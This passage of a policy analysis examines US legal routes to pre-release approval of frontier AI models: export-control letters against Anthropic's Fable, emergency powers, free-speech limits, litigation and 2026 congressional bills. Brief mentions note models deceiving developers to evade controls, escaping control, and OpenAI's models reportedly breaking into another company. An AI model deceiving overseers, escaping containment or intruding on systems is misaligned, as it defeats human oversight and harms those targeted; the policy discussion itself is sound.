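The first row shows the weakness of using export control to block releases. Commerce never had the power to cut off Americans' access to Fable. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. If developers build reliable nationality checks, they would lose their foreign customers and some customers in the United States after a future letter, but could keep selling the model to everyone else.

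Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was already published. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it looks weak for a hosted model, because the public could use Fable without obtaining the software. The argument would be much stronger for an open-weight developer. Export law is therefore least useful against open-weight releases, the only kind that officials can't reverse.

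### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce had earlier tried a more conventional control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It did not regulate people who only used a model.

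On 13 May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it. A press release doesn't repeal a regulation, though many lawyers have since written as if the rule was gone. The law firm Pillsbury recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to rule on the announcement's legal status. BIS didn't remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. A control on weights was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It would not have helped him much, since it couldn't have applied to Fable's users.

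The November rule also deals with remote access. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. This requirement applies to the movement of the chips, so BIS didn't need to call the remote customer's login an export. BIS could have regulated the login directly if the June theory were secure, so its choice may be some evidence that the theory isn't. But it may have had other reasons, such as wanting the data centres to answer for their customers.

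The rule also shows how fast the executive can act. BIS filed it on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The administration could issue a general rule on frontier models as quickly. Mayer Brown suggested using the regulations' holding category for items not yet on the main list, with published technical thresholds. Such a rule would be approval by binding executive rule, level 4 on the ladder, but it would cover only foreign access and would not forbid a release to Americans.

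### Emergency powers, the Defense Production Act and contracts

After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to bar some cloud services for Russia. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling left the power to block transactions intact, because the statute grants it explicitly, but it was a warning against stretching the act to uses Congress didn't mention.

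A more specific problem with using the act against AI models is that an amendment bars the president from using it to control "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied on that kind of limit to stop Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The amendment arguably covers a model that answers questions in text. The government could reply that a working cyberattack is a tool rather than information, which is a fair point about some of Fable's answers but not most. Harvard Law Review considered this route legally weaker than even the export regulations.

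The government could use the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting duty, to require developers to report test results again, but blocking a release would be harder. The act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate materials and services for national defence, and gather information from industry. Before using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Software is hard to describe as scarce because anyone with the file can copy it. Computing power is scarce, so the government might claim a developer's servers for defence work and leave too few for a public launch, but that would be an indirect way to review a model's safety.

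The government's remaining option is to use its contracts. It can make review before release a condition of selling to federal agencies, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argued in May, but it can't use that condition to stop a company from selling to anyone else. Anthropic kept releasing models after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and it sued more than a dozen agencies over the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The White House said no company may dictate how the military operates. That is a good reason for refusing to buy Anthropic's products, but a weaker reason for a label meant to drive other customers away, because the Constitution forbids the government from punishing a contractor for protected speech.

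Voluntary review may also gain some force without further government action. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme tends to become the standard of care once most of an industry joins it. A developer that skipped the review and then had a disaster would have to explain that choice to its insurers and perhaps to a jury.

### Free speech and the Bernstein case

A licence requirement for speech is a "prior restraint", which American courts treat with great suspicion. The question for AI is whether releasing a model is speech.

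The closest case concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as academic work, and export law required him to get a licence before publishing its source code. He sued, arguing that the code expressed ideas to other cryptographers. A federal district court in California agreed in 1996. A Ninth Circuit panel also sided with him in 1999, but its reasoning covered only source code that people read, not the object code that machines run. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. The argument in *Bernstein* is well known, but the case is not binding precedent.

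Model weights look more like object code than like Snuffle's source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, but probably does protect the algorithms behind it and what people write with its help. Protection for what people write would give users a claim even if the developer has none. A novelist who loses access to Fable loses a writing tool, much as if the government had closed a printing shop.

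The government would answer that it is regulating what the model can do, not what anyone says with it, as it would with a machine that picks locks. This argument is persuasive for hacking ability. It would be less persuasive if officials ever held back a model because of its political answers, and outsiders cannot rule that out when the procedure is unpublished.

Even if releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing system could be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed period and to bear the burden of going to court, where a judge must rule promptly. Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system for AI could meet such requirements. The June letter met none of them, because it applied "until further notice" and left Anthropic to negotiate its own release.

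The First Amendment places some limits on informal government requests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, though they may try to persuade them. A developer in OpenAI's position could argue that a request to delay was coercive because it came two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product. The government would point out that OpenAI agreed to the request and that Sam Altman welcomed some government testing.

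### Major questions and limits on judicial review

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher concluded that, because of this doctrine and other rules of administrative law, an agency would need new legislation to run an approval system. Export law explicitly allows Commerce to license exports, but it has no provision for licensing American AI models for the American market, and a court could easily treat that as a major question.

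The government has two good replies to the major questions objection. A letter that bound one company for 18 days is much narrower than the nationwide schemes the Supreme Court has struck down under that doctrine. The Court has also traditionally given presidents more room in national security and foreign affairs. The tariff case weakens the second reply, because three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the president had invoked foreign threats. Commerce could more easily defend a single emergency letter than a standing demand that every developer ask permission before every launch, so the objection would be stronger against a general practice.

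A court may never rule on these arguments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people normally challenge federal agencies. For those decisions, the government does not have to consult the public, and companies lose the ordinary right to have a judge check whether the decision was reasonable. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an official acted wholly outside the law, though the Supreme Court compared the latter claim to "a Hail Mary pass" in 2025. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about secret evidence of foreign espionage. This protection from review may help the government more than the merits of its legal theory.

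Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argued that the result could be worse than the "FDA for AI" that free-market writers fear. A drug company at least knows the standard it must meet and can appeal a refusal, whereas Anthropic had to hold private talks. The comparison is a little generous to drug regulation, which can take years, but Londoño is right that the lack of a known standard is a problem, because a company can't easily prove in court that officials misapplied a standard they never published.

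### The lawsuits, and why developers stay out of them

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued over the June 12 directive before any AI company did. It filed suit in Washington on June 23 because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion claimed that the directive exceeded the export-control act, the emergency-powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that a model's output is protected informational material. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and to block its enforcement while the case proceeded.

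A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls. That gave the government an obvious argument that the case was moot, meaning a judge had nothing left to decide. Export cases often end this way. In a 2007 case about the State Department's arms-export decisions, the D.C. Circuit found the dispute moot and also vacated the lower court's opinion. In 2020 the Second Circuit dismissed a constitutional challenge to arms-export licensing as moot after deciding that the rules didn't apply to what the plaintiff wanted to do. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files.

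Legion has a better reply than some of those plaintiffs had. A defendant can't normally end a lawsuit by pausing the challenged conduct if it is likely to resume it. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He didn't concede that Commerce had lacked the power to restrict them, so he could use that power against the next model. Legion would still have to persuade a judge that another order is reasonably likely and would hurt it again.

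Anthropic had the strongest case and the most to lose, but it stayed out of the litigation. When asked about Legion's suit, the company pointed to a statement saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It got Fable back in less than three weeks, probably sooner than it would have through a contested case with appeals. HSF Kramer likewise concluded that negotiation may work faster than litigation for other businesses. A developer also needs the government's cooperation for future models, and winning in court over one letter doesn't stop officials from sending another on a different legal basis.

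Anthropic also had a principled reason to avoid a sweeping legal victory. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic was willing to sue this administration over the supply chain label, which threatened its reputation and offered no quick settlement, but in June it probably judged that cooperating was the better choice. Cooperating gave the government some influence over later launches. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, as Axios reported, recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

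Private groups can also ask a state court to stop frontier development. In California, they might rely on the state's laws against unfair business practices. Under the main statute, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies they sued. It would amount to prior approval only if the judge let those companies release each model once someone had certified it as safe.

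### How long approval in practice could last

Approval in practice could probably continue on this legal basis until the end of 2028, as long as developers still prefer a short delay to a fight. The June letter was legally weak, but someone has to be willing to sue, and Commerce can end most suits by withdrawing the order. When officials only call and ask for a two-week delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, there is no order to challenge.

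The arrangement would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge if officials held up a valuable model for months. The developer would lose more by waiting than by suing, and could ask a judge to rule while the order was still in force. The government would take an even greater risk by refusing to let an American company publish open weights, since the exclusion for published software and the *Bernstein* argument would both favour the developer. If officials want to keep the power, they have good reason to use it briefly and to settle any lawsuit before a judge rules.

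A company could also test the government's threat to block a release without going to court, by checking its users' nationality and releasing the model only to Americans. Commerce would have no obvious way to stop that under export law. Officials would then have to rely on contracts or emergency powers, or ask Congress for new authority.

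## The bills that would put approval into law

Export law doesn't clearly give officials the power to stop a release, but Congress could. Of the main bills that members wrote in 2026, only the MONITOR Act would make every covered model wait for the government's approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December. The others would let officials stop a model they judged dangerous, or would have auditors check the company that built it. Neither chamber has passed any of these bills, and the ones already introduced lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

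### Approval, blocking and auditing

These designs differ clearly in what happens if officials never answer. Suppose that Corvid, the fictional company from earlier sections, finishes a model on 1 March 2028 and plans to release it on 1 April, but the office in charge is too busy to look at it. Under an approval law, Corvid can't release the model until the office approves it. Under a law that only gives officials the power to block a release, Corvid can go ahead on 1 April because nobody has ordered it not to. Corvid can also go ahead under an audit law because the release doesn't depend on a certificate, although its auditor may already have found weaknesses in its precautions and told it to correct them.

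A shortage of government testers delays companies under an approval law but lets dangerous models through under a blocking law. CAISI is small, so this difference could determine how either kind of law works in its first years.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills they considered serious: MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models. They wrote that only MONITOR creates "a full-on licensing regime", but they judged SAFE the strongest of the three because it would put government testers inside the companies and hold models to standards that the government sets. A law that doesn't require approval can be stricter than one that does, especially if the approving office says yes to everything.

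The first table covers the power over releases, and the second covers appeals, penalties, state law and timing. A dash means that the sponsors' statements and the press accounts named in this section give no detail on that point.

| Text | Who is covered | Who tests | Must release wait for a yes? | Who can block, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Private auditors | No | No federal agency |
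| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for bigger companies | Private verifiers, for the biggest companies | No | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | — | Private verifiers | No | The government, for dangerous models |
| Senate draft, September | Developers of the most advanced models | Still in dispute | Not as reported | The government, for models it judges unsafe |
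| MONITOR Act, December | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers | Yes | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests come first; no separate licence reported | Commerce Secretary, for unacceptable danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Developers of the most powerful systems | — | No | Homeland Security Secretary, for systems that can cause catastrophic harm |

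| Text | Appeal | Penalties | State law | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | — | — | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court in Washington | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order; prison if wilful | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Emergency power at once; main duties after a year |
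| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | — | — | Leaves stronger state laws in place | — |
| Senate draft, September | Federal court | — | Overrides state AI laws | — |
| MONITOR Act, December | — | — | Leaves stronger state laws in place | — |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Sponsors promise due process | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Emergency power almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
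| AI Kill Switch Act, July | — | — | — | — |

### The FRONTIER Act and the draft it came from

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in early June. The draft was 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity, research and frontier models. It came out within days of Trump's June executive order but would have given officials less power over releases than they used that month. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. The draft offered $100 million a year to set standards and oversee the auditors, more than six times CAISI's operating budget.

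The sponsors then took out the parts on frontier models and reworked them over seven weeks, according to a Trahan statement on Capitol Releases. They introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), had three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

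The bill applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for larger ones. A developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years counts as "large" and must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. One that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion counts as "very large" and must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body, licensed by Commerce, that has continuous access to the company's records.

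These verifiers must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A verifier that finds a deficiency prescribes corrective action. If it finds that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

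None of this delays an ordinary release. A developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, but it may do so on the day it releases the model. The audit part of the bill therefore ranks no higher than level 1 on the six-level ladder.

One weakness of the bill is that the new Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them under the law.

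### How an emergency order would work

The July bill's main power over releases is in section 8, which was not in the June draft. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, described the bill as still mainly about visibility but with "a big stick attached". The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding.

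Suppose that Commerce serves Corvid with a provisional order on 1 April 2028:

- By 11 April Corvid must apply for a hearing if it wants one.
- By 11 May, if Corvid applied on the last day, Commerce must hold the hearing and decide. Commerce bears the burden of proof.
- On 16 May the provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it.
- A final order issued on 11 May would last until 9 August, and Commerce could renew it for up to 90 days at a time if it made a new finding each time.

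Until there is a final order, no court can review the provisional one unless Corvid claims that the law itself violates the Constitution. Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Corvid could therefore be off the market for 40 days before it had an ordinary right to challenge the order in court. The government's 18-day ban on Fable 5 and OpenAI's 13-day wait to release GPT-5.6 were both shorter than that.

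The developer would still be better off than Anthropic was in June. Commerce would have to tell it which acts or circumstances created the danger and what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and applied until further notice.

Section 8 also contains a clause that could end de facto approval. It makes the emergency order the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials restricted a model on that ground in another way, they could not enforce the restriction, and the developer could sue. The clause covers action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, which might include a telephone call like the one OpenAI received.

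But the clause applies only if officials act at least substantially on that ground. Lutnick's stated reason for restricting Fable was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. An official who gave that reason again could argue that the clause didn't apply, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason. Even so, a law like the July bill would give developers less reason to wait for informal approval, so legislation on frontier AI could make approval less common.

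In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a related complaint about this draft, arguing that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already is. The draft did include a power to block launches. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the trigger as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Such a power may do little if it replaces broader powers and the trigger is hard to prove. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

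In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version keeps the private verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, sets no binding federal safety standards, and no longer overrides stronger state laws. The revised bill is more acceptable to Democrats but has lost its leading Republican, Obernolte. He hasn't formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

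### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Schiff's position changed within a few months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them everywhere. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, goes much further by requiring approval before models are released. If Congress enacted it, the United States would reach level 5, approval by statute.

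Under MONITOR, private verification organisations would examine the models and the government would decide whether to approve them. This might help with the staffing problem, since companies could hire testers faster than a federal office could. But the government would rely on evidence from firms that compete for developers' business, and officials who distrusted a verifier's report would need enough expertise to explain why.

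Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is true of what happened to GPT-5.6, but it overstates the administration's policy as a whole, since companies still officially decide when to release. A statute would also give every developer the same duty under known rules, which the telephone calls didn't do.

The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and are still writing the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues also describe a broader system in which government evaluators would test each model before its developer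 used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it.

Whether this amounts to approval depends on wording that the sponsors haven't settled, possibly a single sentence about what a developer may do while the evaluators are still working. If Corvid can't release its model until the evaluators find that it meets the standards, the law requires approval, whatever its sponsors call it. If Corvid may release a model that it believes meets the standards unless the Secretary objects, the law gives the Secretary the power to block a release but doesn't require approval.

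SAFE goes further than a release rule in two other ways. It covers internal use, which the June executive order barely addresses. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits might prevent a company from finishing a model that an approval office would have refused.

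SAFE's main drawback is that most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment. For the tests to be running by the end of 2028, Trump would have to sign the bill by the end of June 2027. The bill can no longer meet the stricter deadline of 1 January 2028, because he would have had to sign it by 1 July 2026, before the outline existed. The emergency power would take effect much sooner, but it is only a power to stop a model in a crisis.

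### The Senate draft and the kill switch

The Senate has produced the least text, but its negotiators are the most powerful people working on any of these proposals. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of their draft. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

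The negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If that testing had to end in a finding before release, the Senate draft would come close to SAFE. As reported in September, the draft would let the government block a release, so a company could go ahead unless the government stopped it.

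The AI Kill Switch Act concerns models already in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response is meant to match the severity of the incident, starting with a slowdown.

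Lieu's office presented the bill partly as a response to the June dispute, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. The bill would replace that improvised recall with a lawful one, but developers could still release a model like Fable without approval. An open-weight developer might be unable to comply, since it can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the bill could discourage open-weight releases even though it doesn't mention approval.

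### From a bill to a law

Most bills die in committee. A committee normally holds a "markup", a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Trahan and Obernolte both sit, handles most frontier AI legislation. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was still pressing on 24 August for a markup in September. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Subramanyam also wanted to add language on keeping models contained.

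On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in calling on House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying that child safety legislation came first, but said in September that the committee might still hold one.

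On 3 January 2027 every bill from this Congress expires, and members who want to continue must reintroduce theirs under new numbers. Little progress will be lost, because none of these bills has advanced far. Schiff introduced MONITOR with a month left, probably mainly to establish a position for the next Congress. Democrats will then have the majority, so committee chairs will change. The top Democrat on Senate Commerce, who would normally succeed Cruz as chair, published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

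The new Democratic majority in the Senate can't pass an approval law alone. A minority can keep debate open on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it, so Democrats will need Republican votes. Budget bills are exempt from this rule, but only for provisions about taxes and spending. A requirement to get approval before releasing a model would almost certainly not qualify.

Then the bill goes to Trump, who will be president past both deadlines. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Congress adjourns for good within ten days of sending him the bill, not counting Sundays, he can also block it by not signing it, and Congress can't override him. An approval bill that Congress passed in the last days of December 2028 could fail this way.

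It isn't obvious what Trump would do. His administration has a reason to want a statute, because the June directive has a weak legal basis. But the informal arrangement lets officials ask for a delay without publishing a standard, proving anything at a hearing or answering to a judge. Any bill that gave them a clear power to block releases would probably impose some of those duties.

The annual defence bill offers a way around some of these obstacles. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, usually in December, and members attach unrelated measures to it because few colleagues want to vote against military pay. An AI provision in the bill wouldn't need its own 60 votes, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop it. After this month's bill, the next chance comes in late 2027, before the strict deadline, and another comes in late 2028, before the loose deadline.

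But the leaders of the armed services committees usually want the agreement of the committees responsible for a subject before they add a measure on it to the defence bill, so a determined chair or senior member of a commerce committee can often keep a measure out. House Republican leaders considered using the defence bill in late 2025 to override state AI laws but gave up. A short provision giving the National Security Agency a right to test models would fit more naturally in a defence bill than one creating a civilian licensing office at the Commerce Department, so a measure drafted for this route would probably be narrower than MONITOR.

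### What each side wants from preemption

The argument has been as much about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, as about safety, because the two sides want different things from a federal law. Many Republicans and AI companies have wanted preemption from Congress more than anything else.

On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. States with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The order couldn't cancel state laws, because a president can't do that alone, and the Justice Department has to persuade judges one law at a time. In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress to override the state laws. In its framework, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press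 national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection.

Congress had shown little willingness to preempt state AI laws without something in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption therefore needed to offer federal safety rules in exchange, and supporters of safety rules could offer to back preemption.

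The state laws are fairly mild. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) found that those in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| State law | In force | Main duties for large developers | Approval before release? |
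|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |

Companies could comply with all three laws and still release any model they liked. They probably want preemption more to block future state laws than to escape these. Obernolte warned of a "patchwork" of state regulations, and a single large state could impose rules that companies would struggle to avoid anywhere in the country.

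The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. The override extended beyond laws on catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), it would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework so far for frontier safety, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

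By July the sponsors had moved closer to the states in substance too. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted, for example, that the June draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include. The July bill added them. It also narrowed the override to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. The July bill dropped the draft's three-year limit on the override, however.

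The July text would have barred states from requiring "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. It didn't require federal approval either. Had it passed, opponents of prior approval would have gained protection against such state requirements and kept most of their existing freedom to release models.

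Safety groups still objected. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the override and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. In September ARI (2026) joined other groups in asking Senate leaders for a federal floor that states could build on. By December all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place, a change that Hashim and colleagues called remarkable. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, praised it for letting Utah set its own safeguards.

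Dropping preemption makes the bills better for the people who most want strong safety rules, but it leaves them with less to offer opponents in exchange for support. A Republican senator who dislikes new federal powers might have accepted them in return for an end to state regulation, and so might Trump, who has been trying to end it for a year. Such a senator now gets both the federal powers and the state laws. The Senate draft still included preemption in September, so the Senate leaders and the House sponsors have been moving further apart on it.

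Democrats might accept a partial override of state laws in return for a power to block dangerous models, with a right of appeal. The same trade would be harder for MONITOR, because its opponents would want a larger concession for accepting a requirement to get permission for every release, and its supporters would be the most reluctant to weaken the states. The federal bill most likely to pass the Senate is therefore probably not the one that requires approval.

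### Earlier licensing proposals

Members of both parties have proposed licensing before. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for, among other things, risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

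That framework was less strict than its reputation suggests. The licence covered a company and its procedures, more like a restaurant's permit than the approval of a drug, so a licensed company might have released successive models without seeking approval for each. Congress still didn't enact it. Nor did the previous Congress enact S. 5616, a later Senate bill on extreme AI risks, even though its drafters promised to protect the American industry's lead and avoid shutting out new companies.

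Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill closer to true approval. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, would create an Energy Department programme to test the most advanced systems. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for future rules, but a developer couldn't put a system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced.

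Given these failures, MONITOR's introduction is weak evidence that it will pass. Any senator can introduce a bill, and MONITOR lacks the sponsors from both parties that the earlier proposals had. But in 2023 licensing was meant to address dangers that most members of Congress considered distant. By late 2026 the government had already forced two models off the market, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Legislators can now debate how to regulate a power that officials are already using.

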